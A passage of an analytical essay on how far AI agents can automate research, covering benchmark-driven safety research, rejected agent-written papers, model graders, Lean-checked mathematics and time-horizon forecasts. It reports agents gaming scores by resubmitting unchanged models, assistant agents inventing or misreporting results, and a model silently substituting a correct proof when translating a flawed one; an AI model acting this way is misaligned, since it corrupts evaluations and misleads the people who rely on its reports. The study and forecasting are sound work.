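The researchers also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the ten problems, allowing up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The agents cost roughly $4 an hour and the people $150.

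This comparison favors the agents, as Chen and colleagues point out. The people submitted their ideas once and could not revise them after seeing a score, while the agents' best method was the best of about 150. With that many methods, luck can raise the top score. If the scores had random errors with a standard deviation of two points (an invented figure), the best of 150 equally good methods would appear about five points better than it was, and the best of four only about two. The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a better score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model".

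Luck in the scoring can't explain the improvement on the hidden benchmarks, though, because nobody used those to pick the top method. The agents did find methods that work. They also didn't seem to need help with ideas, since 30 runs that started from a human idea did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction.

### Research without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents questions that nobody could score automatically. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One was how language models' personas are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data a model receives no longer resembles the data it was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for its own computing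 and a further budget for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents handled the engineering, running hundreds of experiments, repairing crashed machines and producing complete papers. They didn't get stuck in a loop of errors, though nine of eleven colleagues had predicted they would. People stepped in three times, to repair a bug in the software that ran the agents, to extend the deadline by a day, and to ask for a more readable version.

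The agents went wrong in deciding what the evidence showed and what to try next. One agent had set aside about 42 hours to explore methods but settled on one after five hours. The other considered six ways to detect changed data and rejected them all within fourteen hours, based on small experiments. It still had 110 hours left, but it went on to write a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this inference "a huge leap".

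The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. Two papers are a small sample, but a rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures, and the faults the reviewers describe do not seem to be matters of taste.

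| | Chen and colleagues | Kirgis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Reduce a kind of misbehavior that benchmarks measure | Answer an open question |
| Feedback during the work | Benchmark scores after every attempt | Written reviews by AI |
| Final judges | Hidden benchmarks and an AI audit | Authors of the original papers |
| Result | Improvement on all ten problems | Both papers rejected |

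The same model did well on tasks with a score and badly on tasks without one, as the verifiability view predicts. This result also suggests that by mid-2026, skills from checkable work had carried over to the engineering side of research but much less to the judgment research requires.

Decomposability explains the contrast about equally well. In the first study, every attempt began in a fresh session, and the agent knew about earlier attempts only from its notes and the shared results. This closely resembles the relay of strangers described by the commenter on Greenblatt's post. In the second study, an agent had to keep one argument coherent for six days, and it gradually lost track of its instructions, including the limit on the paper's length.

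The two studies also set different standards for success. An agent in the first succeeded if it improved on an untrained model, while one in the second had to produce something comparable to months of work by a research team. Conference reviewers might well have rejected the short papers from the first study too.

An experiment on one of the two open questions could distinguish between these explanations. A machine can score a detector for changed data by how many changes it catches and how often it raises a false alarm. An experimenter could give one agent the question as Kirgis and colleagues posed it, and another agent the same question plus an automatic score on hidden data. If the second agent kept exploring and found a working detector, the lack of a score would have been the main obstacle. If it also gave up after fourteen hours, the main obstacle would have been something else.

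### Models as graders

The most general way to build a checker is to use another model. A developer writes a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain, and a grading model awards points for each item. For a proposal about the shop's installment plan, the rubric might list who qualifies, what happens after a missed payment, and how much the shop would lose to customers who never pay. A machine can then score a task that has no test suite thousands of times an hour, and the total points can serve as a reward in training.

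It also changes what the model learns. A proposal can cover every item on the list and still recommend terms that ruin the shop.

Kim makes a useful point about how much a grader can know. Suppose that *y* is a solution to a problem *x*, that *v* is whether the solution is correct, and that *z* is anything an AI produces from the problem and the solution alone, such as a critique or a set of tests. Then

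$$I(z; v \mid x) \le I(y; v \mid x)$$

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. The critique can't contain more information about correctness than the solution already did. It can still help a grader with limited time, just as a reader may spot a faulty step only after someone has underlined it. But tests that an agent writes from the shop's request will not reveal what the shop forgot to mention. For that, the grader needs something from outside, such as an expert's answer, the old program, or an actual customer.

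The study by Chen and colleagues partly tests model graders, since a language model scored some of the benchmarks. The agents' methods held up on new tests when the agents had optimized against several benchmarks at once, but not when they had optimized against only one. Several imperfect graders that assess different aspects of a problem can therefore be much more useful than one, which fits Iyengar's finding that extra checkers help if they make different mistakes.

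Adding a grader for novelty gave mixed results. Two agents could try an idea only after a model approved it as new. The winning method's novelty score, as rated by the model, rose from 39 to 64 for one kind of misbehavior and from 42 to 66 for another, well above the scores for the human ideas. In the Petri audit, the more novel method did much better on one problem but worse on the other, so satisfying the grader did not reliably lead to better research.

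In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared only about 2,400 training examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, that version scored 65% on Petri, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full safety training. Petri both guided the search and measured the outcome, so some of the gain may reflect training to score well on Petri rather than better behavior in general. Two of the three researchers were affiliated with Anthropic.

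The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues also had AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents' own reviewing model never accepted a draft, but its verdicts were milder than the experts', usually a "weak reject" for papers that the experts rejected outright. It also listed the fatal problems among many trivial ones. An outside reviewing tool recommended accepting some early drafts, and both agents gave its reviews too much weight.

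Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reviewer of this kind could speed up AI research if developers used it in training, provided it can tell good work from bad. Their experiment can't show that it can, because both papers were bad. A reviewer that rejected everything would have the same perfect record but be useless in training. A simple next step would be to give the AI reviewer the original human papers as well, without saying which are which.

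Human judgment is also a fairly noisy standard for training such a grader. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

The agents made poor use of the criticism they received. When a reviewer objected to the basic design of an experiment, the agents added a caveat to the paper and carried on. David Africa, one of the human reviewers, noticed that the agents' hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as they discarded earlier ones. Greenblatt's agents had similar trouble finding good ideas on a research problem with good checks.

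Some research is hard for people to grade as well. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that research on making AI systems safe includes vague tasks where people and agents overlook the same errors. The research could then look convincing but be wrong, even if no agent was trying to deceive anyone. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to such work. Their agents had nothing to optimize for a kind of misbehavior that nobody had noticed yet. Some dangerous kinds may also appear only after an agent has worked for days, which would allow far fewer attempts.

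### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics has a much stricter checker than a grading model. Proofs can be written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check that every step follows from earlier ones. If Lean accepts a proof, it almost certainly proves the statement as written in Lean, whether a person or an AI produced it.

OpenAI's use of Lean grew quickly in 2026. In February, it published attempts at ten research-level problems and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that their correctness was hard to establish without expert review. By the summer, it had published ten new results, each with a Lean proof, in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. People wrote those papers with the model, and the computing needed to find the solutions would have cost about $2,000 in total at public prices.

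On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), so the release mixes checked and unchecked work.

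OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing 722. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which broke the argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised fourteen others, some to repair proofs. It says an internal audit found the problems, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

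Three withdrawals out of 722 are weak evidence of how many manuscripts are wrong, because hardly anyone had had time to read them. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or repairable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly worried about the results without a Lean proof. Alex Townsend of Cornell thinks OpenAI should have announced the verified results first. Comparing error rates between results with and without Lean proofs a year from now, after experts have read both, would provide valuable evidence.

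The release also shows how much Lean doesn't check. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist who has worked extensively with Lean, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found only seven relevant and only one formally verified. Another mathematician said he would probably have deleted some of the texts if a stranger had emailed them to him. A Lean proof also doesn't show that a theorem is new or interesting. Scientific American describes a result by OpenAI's Astra model that was less original than it first seemed, because its key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019.

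Even the correctness of the paper can remain uncertain. A month before the big release, OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and published a Lean proof alongside the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the paper with the Lean proof in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* and found that they do not match.

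They explain how this can happen with a school-level example. The polynomial

$$p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x-1)^2(x+1)$$

is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The researchers wrote a false proof of this, based on the wrong factorization (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², and asked GPT-6 Astra to translate it into Lean. Astra returned a correct proof with the right factors, which Lean accepted. Someone who saw only Lean's verdict might conclude that the original argument was fine, when in fact the model had quietly replaced it.

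One lemma in the Navier–Stokes paper claims a bound on the solution of an equation that depends on four extra derivatives of the input. The Lean version needs five, so it proves a weaker statement, and it uses a different calculation. Elsewhere, the two proofs also differ in their bounds and in the arguments for them. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean proof supports the theorem but doesn't show that the written argument for it holds, though they don't claim that the written proof is wrong.

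They also prove that faithfully translating mathematical prose is, in general, harder than deciding whether a program will ever stop. The proof covers every possible text, so it doesn't rule out reliable translation of ordinary papers. The mismatch they found in practice is more telling. What people received differed from what the checker had approved, as in the data-table migration studied by Ma and colleagues.

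How much this matters depends on what the reader needs. An engineer who only needs to know whether a formula is true can rely on the Lean proof, provided someone has confirmed that the Lean statement correctly expresses the formula, but a mathematician who hopes to learn a method from the paper still has to read it. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Anders Hansen himself believes the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs.

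### What the companies report about themselves

Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures in September 2026 on how much of their research AI now does. Outsiders have not verified either set.

Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, though people still supervise this work. The company used its own models to rate how far Claude led each piece of work, so the growth could partly reflect how those models assign ratings.

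OpenAI said that it now had an automated research intern, a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people set the priorities. It also reported that more than half of its agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had still needed human intervention. This figure is more informative than most because it distinguishes completing a task from completing it without help.

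Neither company divided its figures by how easily a machine can check the work. The 26% is consistent with the verifiability view if it consists mostly of speeding up code and tuning training runs, but if it includes choosing which experiments to run, it would be evidence that success on checkable work carries over. OpenAI's description uses the term "well-defined", which suggests the figure is mostly code speedups and tuning.

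### Priorities, budgets and the decision to migrate

Organizational work includes setting priorities, coordinating people, and deciding whether to do a project. The research experiments by Kirgis and colleagues included a little of this work, because each agent had to manage money, time, and assistants.

The agents could check their remaining budget at any time, and often did, but they got no feedback on whether they were spending it well. Two of them finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, even though their own reviewer was still rejecting the paper. GPT-5.6 Sol made the opposite mistake. It used up its $3,000 in just over two days, spending most of it on trying out ideas and leaving only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper. The agents handled coordination better than budgeting. The researchers found five cases in which an assistant agent had invented or misreported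 results, and the agent in charge caught all five.

The owners of the payment service face a harder question of this type in deciding whether to leave Java 8. They can test the upgrade once they have chosen to make it, but they have no comparable way to check the decision itself.

The outcome comes late, and the main benefit might be preventing a break-in three years from now, which nobody will notice. People disagree about what a good outcome is. The programmers may be glad to work with a modern version while the finance director sees two months of work that brought in no money, and both can be right. The owners also can't go back and try the other choice.

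A rough calculation shows how much this slows learning. Suppose a poor adviser makes the right decision 50% of the time and a good one 60%, and suppose that people could agree afterwards on which decisions were right. For an 80% chance of telling the two apart by the usual statistical standard, the number of decisions needed is about

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.842\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4}}{0.6 - 0.5}\right)^2 \approx 153$$

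A company that faces two such decisions a year would need about 76 years to collect the 153 verdicts that a developer training a model on Java upgrades can collect in a morning.

A larger company could pool decisions from many teams, or score the parts that have quick answers, such as how closely an estimate matched the actual cost. A developer could also train a model on past decisions. But the records rarely show what would have happened if people had chosen differently, so the model would mostly learn to choose as managers did. Something similar may already be happening in research funding. *Research with AI Agents* cites an analysis of American grant proposals in which those written with AI were closer in content to ideas that had already been funded. According to the article, agents can find gaps in research and rank them by feasibility, but experts still need to judge how important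 a question is to patients or society.

Its example of citations shows how a check can cover only the easy part of a task. Agents that search the web now rarely invent sources, but in roughly a quarter to a half of citations by current models, the source exists and fits the topic without supporting the claim. A program can confirm in a second that an article exists, but someone has to read it to find out whether it supports the claim.

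OpenAI also left a decision of this kind to people in its latest mathematical work. In late October, the company said that its model had proved part of another famous problem, on the Yang–Mills theory in physics. It withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists considered what to do with it. Whether the proof is valid has a definite answer, but whether to publish it before anyone understands it is a judgment call, like whether to migrate.

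### Persuasion

Persuasion looks like a counterexample to the hypothesis. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) reports that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and raised nearly three times as much real money in donations as professional canvassers. There is no test of whether a persuasive argument is correct, and a false speech can change many minds. Yet AI outperformed experts at persuasion while agents were still failing to write an acceptable research paper.

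A defender of the hypothesis can answer that persuasion has a measurable outcome. A charity knows within minutes whether someone gave money and how much. The result for a single listener is noisy, but a developer can collect thousands of results. A busy charity would collect in a day the 153 verdicts that would take a company 76 years. Most of Wei's conditions therefore hold.

The answer is reasonable, but it could apply to almost any task. The shop's profit is a number, and so is the length of time before a chief executive is fired. If every number that arrives eventually counts as a check, then every task is checkable and the hypothesis predicts nothing. Forecasters have to define what counts as a check in advance to keep the hypothesis testable. One possible rule is that a developer must be able to collect ten thousand scored attempts in a month and trace each score to what the model did.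 This rule would include donations but exclude the decision to migrate.

Even under such a rule, a model could succeed at a measurable task for reasons unrelated to the measurement. Under the hypothesis, measurement helps through training or through correction during the task. The result would fit the training explanation well if developers had rewarded the model for donations. Otherwise, the skill must have come from somewhere else, perhaps from the enormous amount of human argument in pretraining or from practice on other tasks. Listeners' replies give the model some feedback during a conversation, but human canvassers get the same feedback. Comparing a model trained on donations with an otherwise identical model that had no such training would settle much of this. If the model without that training also beat the canvassers, the ease of counting donations would have had little to do with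 its success.

The tasks also differ in length. A conversation with a donor takes minutes, while the research questions took days and the migration of Bun took eleven days. Persuasion therefore doesn't refute the careful version of the hypothesis, which compares tasks that are otherwise alike. But a forecaster who defined verifiability as having a test of correctness, and ranked tasks by that alone, would have expected AI to master persuasion much later than it did.

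Counting donations can also reward the wrong behavior, as any checker can. A system that raised more money by exaggerating what the charity achieves would score higher, even though donors might regret giving. If AI leads because outcomes are measurable, its lead should be largest when the result is immediate, such as a gift at the end of a conversation, and smaller when nobody measures the result until much later, such as whether the donor is still giving after a year.

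## What migration results allow one to forecast

In his April 2026 post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt wrote that he had greatly underestimated how much longer agents' 50% time horizon is on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas than on METR's tasks. He had expected it to be about 4 times as long, but now put the ratio at about 20 and thought well over 100 was plausible. Migrations like Bun's are tasks of this kind, so a forecaster who knew the ratio could use them to estimate when agents will be able to do other work of the same length.

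The ratio is one expert's guess, and the horizon it multiplies is also uncertain. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks. Twenty times that is 240 hours, or six working weeks. But *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, a Planned Obsolescence post by Ajeya Cotra of METR, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which becomes a range of under 3 to 33 working weeks when multiplied by 20. Few of METR's tasks still challenge the best models, which makes the estimates more sensitive to the method of analysis. When METR fixed one modeling mistake in March, its horizon estimates for recent models fell by up to 20% (METR 2026).

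Horizons can also differ this much for reasons that have little to do with checks. METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer use than on software tasks, even though it had to score both kinds of task. Greenblatt thinks agents do worse on METR's tasks mostly because of the tasks themselves, including how easily an agent can check them and improve its work in small steps. He thinks better tools for writing tests and working through the failures would help moderately.

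He also estimated that horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies are 2 to 3 times shorter than on METR's tasks. This second gap did not seem to be growing quickly.

### Turning the gap into a delay

As with messy tasks, if both horizons grow equally fast, the delay is the number of doublings between them times the doubling time. A ratio of 20 between the horizons is about 4.3 doublings.

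| Ratio of horizons | Doublings | Delay if horizons double every 4 months | Delay if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (Greenblatt's earlier expectation) | 2 | 8 months | 14 months |
| 20 (his estimate) | 4.3 | 17 months | 30 months |
| 40 to 60 (checkable tasks against tasks inside AI companies) | 5.3 to 5.9 | 21 to 24 months | 37 to 41 months |
| 100 | 6.6 | 27 months | 47 months |

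These delays are inferences from Greenblatt's estimates, not figures he published. If agents could finish half of six-week migrations in February 2026, they would finish half of METR-style tasks of that length around July 2027 at the faster rate, or August 2028 at the slower one.

The doubling time affects the delay more than the exact ratio does. With a doubling time of four months, raising the ratio from 20 to 100 adds only nine months to the delay. At a ratio of 20, lengthening the doubling time from four months to seven adds thirteen. The doubling time was seven months from 2019 to early 2025, and recent estimates are closer to four. *METR Time Horizons*, an online post about the recent speed-up, estimates growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. The post forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending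 on computing and can no longer expand so quickly.

### If checkable tasks improve faster

When the two horizons grow at different rates, the delay changes over time. Let *k* be today's ratio, *d_m* the doubling time on METR's tasks and *d_c* the doubling time on checkable tasks. For a task length that agents first reach on checkable work *t* months from now, the delay is

$$D(t) = d_m \log_2 k + t\left(\frac{d_m}{d_c} - 1\right)$$

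With a ratio of 20 and both doubling times at four months, the delay stays at 17 months. If the doubling time for checkable tasks were three months instead (an invented figure) and the other stayed at four, the delay would be 21 months for task lengths that agents reach on checkable tasks a year from now, and 25 months for those they reach in two years.

Greenblatt makes the stronger claim that growth on checkable tasks is already faster than exponential. If agents can recover from their mistakes, each doubling should, past some point, be easier than the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before it. Ten doublings then take 26 months, and infinitely many take 40, after which agents could do checkable tasks of any length. If horizons on METR's tasks kept doubling every four months, the delay would reach 31 months after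 the tenth doubling and keep growing without limit.

Progress on other tasks could start to accelerate too, which would shorten the delay again. Greenblatt thinks checkable tasks reach this stage at a lower level of general ability because mistakes are easier to spot. A forecaster would need to know when other tasks will reach it, and can't work that out from the present ratio.

### Small steps shorten the delay, and review lengthens it

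Cotra extends the argument about small steps by suggesting that longer projects seem easier to divide. Several people can't usefully share the hour it takes to debug one failing test, but a project of several person-years nearly always splits into parts. A colleague of hers suggested measuring difficulty by the time a large team would need. On METR's tasks, a team would take about as long as one person, but on longer projects it would be faster. The usual time horizon, which is based on one person's time, could then rise sharply while the agents' underlying ability grew steadily.

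The gap is much smaller by the relay measure, for which Greenblatt accepted a horizon of a few days. Three to five working days is 2 to 3.3 times Opus 4.6's 12 hours, which gives a delay of four to seven months at the faster rate and seven to twelve at the slower. Long projects that can be divided well could therefore follow migrations within about a year, even with worse checks. For a project that can't be divided, agents would need a horizon as long as the project. Cotra adds that dividing a six-month project cleanly enough could itself take two months.

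The success rate an agent needs depends on how much its work relies on human review. If tests reliably catch a failed upgrade, the payment service's owners lose only some computing time, so an agent that succeeds half the time is useful. They would want a much more reliable agent for work where nobody can recognize a failure. METR's time horizons were four to six times shorter at 80% success than at 50%, so at the faster growth rate, agents would reach a given horizon at 80% success 8 to 10 months later.

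Greenblatt's forecast of a 90% horizon of only hours or days implies a longer wait. Growing from a working week to a working year takes 5.6 doublings, or about 23 months at the faster rate, which is longer than the 17-month lead that checkable tasks have over METR's. A bank that insists on 90% reliability could therefore still be waiting for its migrations after less demanding companies have moved on to harder work. Its wait would be much shorter if it trusted its tests to identify the failures, or if the seller guaranteed the result.

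### Four jobs

Suppose a skilled person would need about a month, or 170 working hours, for each of these jobs:

- upgrading a library in the payment service, with good tests;
- building a distributed system that handles refunds on several computers at once and keeps working if one fails;
- answering an open research question, such as how language models' personas are structured;
- deciding whether the shop should stop offering installments.

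The order each view predicts is an inference, since nobody has tested agents on all four.

| Job | If checks matter most | If small steps, an original and few new ideas matter most | If review and responsibility matter most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library upgrade | First | First | Early, unless a missed error would be very costly |
| Distributed system | Second if tests can reproduce timing faults, otherwise much later | Late, because its parts depend on each other | Late, because a rare fault may take months to appear |
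| Research question | Third, because machines can score experiments but not conclusions | Late, though agents could run the separate experiments early | Agents may try early because failure is cheap, but experts must judge the result |
| Retiring a product | Last | Agents could soon prepare the figures, but the choice may depend on things nobody wrote down | Last, because someone has to answer to customers |

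All three views predict that agents will automate the upgrade early, so success at upgrades does little to show which view is right. The distributed system is a better test because the views' predictions differ more there.

Only the first two jobs can be given a rough date. The upgrade was already within the 50% horizon in February 2026, by Greenblatt's estimate. If the distributed system resembles METR's tasks, it would come within that horizon around May 2027 at the faster rate or May 2028 at the slower. If it is more like the tasks inside AI companies, those dates move to late 2027 and the winter of 2028–29. The system's interdependent parts could push the dates back further.

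The research question has no measured horizon to extrapolate, and one can't estimate a growth rate from the two rejected papers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues. Working time is the wrong measure for the decision about installments. A manager might make that decision in an afternoon, and agents have long been able to do an afternoon's programming, but it is hard to tell whether the decision is right.

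### The forecast for the end of 2026

Greenblatt predicted that by the end of 2026 the 50% horizon on checkable tasks would be "years to decades". By mid-November the evidence supported a horizon of months, and perhaps a year or more, but not decades.

The port of Bun, about three person-years of work by Sumner's estimate, is the best public example in his favor, although he supervised the agents nearly every day. Companies are also more likely to publicize a success than a failure, whereas a 50% horizon of three years means agents succeed on half of all such jobs, including unpublicized ones. However, no model had rebuilt any of MirrorCode's large programs by June, though even the hardest are only weeks to months of work, and much stronger models have appeared since.

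Cotra's forecast allows a rough cross-check. Early in 2026, she raised her estimate of the year-end time horizon on METR's tasks from 24 hours to over 100. At 100 hours, a ratio of 20 would give 2,000 hours, or one working year, and a ratio of 100 would give five working years. Greenblatt's "decades" would therefore require a larger ratio or faster growth on METR's tasks.

A proper test would be expensive. Bun's migration cost $165,000 in computing, so running agents on 100 jobs of that size would cost $16.5 million. Someone would still have to estimate how long people would take to do each job.

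In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt also expected that in early 2027 agents would succeed, without help, more than half the time at tasks that would take a skilled engineer at an AI company a full working day. OpenAI's figures imply that its agents had not reached that level in September 2026, when they completed fewer than half of all four-to-eight-hour tasks without help.

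In the same post, he expected AI to make research engineering inside the companies perhaps twice as fast. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's employees now report an average speedup of about 12 times. METR treats this as very weak evidence because the figures came from informal polls. The figures also describe people working with AI, who can become much faster before agents can do the whole job alone.

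### How much AI research is cheap to check?

In April, Greenblatt gave about a 30% chance that by the end of 2028, a leading AI company would lose less by firing all its human researchers and programmers than by going back to the AI of 2020. He gave about a 26% chance of full automation, where firing them would slow progress by only about 5%, up from his earlier estimate of around 15%. One of his main reasons for the increase was AI's success on large checkable tasks, although he thinks such tasks make up a fairly small part of current AI research.

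| Cheap to check | Expensive or hard to check |
|---|---|
| Writing a faster version of an experiment and comparing it with a slow version known to be correct | Speeding up a full-scale training run, where each test is itself an expensive experiment |
| Building simple, well-specified internal tools | Choosing an experiment and interpreting its results |
| Trying different prompts on a cheap benchmark | Judging whether an environment for training models is any good |

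Amdahl's law, which Liang adapted for human judgment, shows why the proportions matter. If agents made a share *s* of the researchers' work instantaneous and didn't help with the rest, that work as a whole would speed up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-s}$$

Automating 30% of the work speeds up the whole by a factor of 1.4, automating 50% by a factor of 2, and automating 90% by a factor of 10. Greenblatt therefore expects agents that are very good only at tasks that are easy to check to provide a moderate speed-up before the companies run into another bottleneck.

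He sees ways around this. Extremely capable agents might replace some expensive experiments with huge numbers of small ones. Much current progress also comes from fairly unexciting work, so agents with mediocre judgment could help a lot if they were fast and people supplied the ideas. But he thinks agents are at least several years from using expensive resources as well as the best human experts. Full automation by 2028 would therefore require unusually fast progress in judgment, or research methods that need less of it.

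### What changed in November

On November 5, after eleven weeks inside Anthropic, METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3, and it guessed that AI caused about 80% of this acceleration. AI progress at Anthropic would then be about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI). His forecast could still turn out right, because the speedup from AI would be about 1.24 times at the bottom of METR's range.

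METR's estimate depends heavily on an index of benchmark scores. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caveat that the index measures easily verified tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress could have doubled on these tasks and risen much less elsewhere. The estimate also depends on which models METR counts. Including models from all developers lowers the factor from 1.9 to 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't resolve this uncertainty.

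If the doubling is real, agents may already be doing much more than the easily checked part of research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more productive researchers would have to be. Models improve through more computing and better methods, so if growth in computing hasn't sped up, methods must be improving 2 to 3 times as fast. Finding better methods takes labor and experiments, and if the two matter equally, labor must be 4 to 9 times as productive. Cotra raises this to about 10 because good ideas get harder to find.

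By Amdahl's law, a tenfold speed-up would require agents to make 90% of the work instantaneous if the rest took as long as before. That is hard to reconcile with Greenblatt's view that little of the work is easy to check. But agents could also speed up the work they can't finish alone. If they made that part three times as fast, they would need to make only 70% of the total instantaneous. METR's interviews support this explanation, since Anthropic's staff said that research advances mainly with AI assistance rather than through fully autonomous contributions. Anthropic reports that Claude can match skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but is much weaker at choosing goals. METR's estimate of the acceleration may also be too high.

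Several forecasters now expect earlier dates than they did before the report. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean a system that a company would choose over the best human researchers working without AI. Lifland's previous median was around 2030. Their simple extrapolations range from July 2027 to mid-2028, but several depend on the same METR report or on Anthropic's ratings of its own work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

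Mowshowitz puts the chance of such a system in 2027 below 50% in *Quickly, There's No Time*, and worries that some people are overreacting. In the spring, a commenter on Greenblatt's post gave one reason for doubt, which is that agents may mostly speed up discoveries that current computing power already puts within easy reach. An advance two years away might then come a year early, while one ten years away would come hardly any sooner.

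Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expects AI to start automating AI research within a year or two, as it has already done in mathematics. But mathematicians can check many results in Lean, while AI researchers have no comparable way to decide which expensive experiment to run. METR could make these forecasts easier to judge by reporting the speed-up separately for research that agents can check easily and research that they can't. A similar speed-up in both would suggest that verifiability no longer limits agents in AI research, while a much smaller one in the hard-to-check research would make the forecasts for 2027 look too early.
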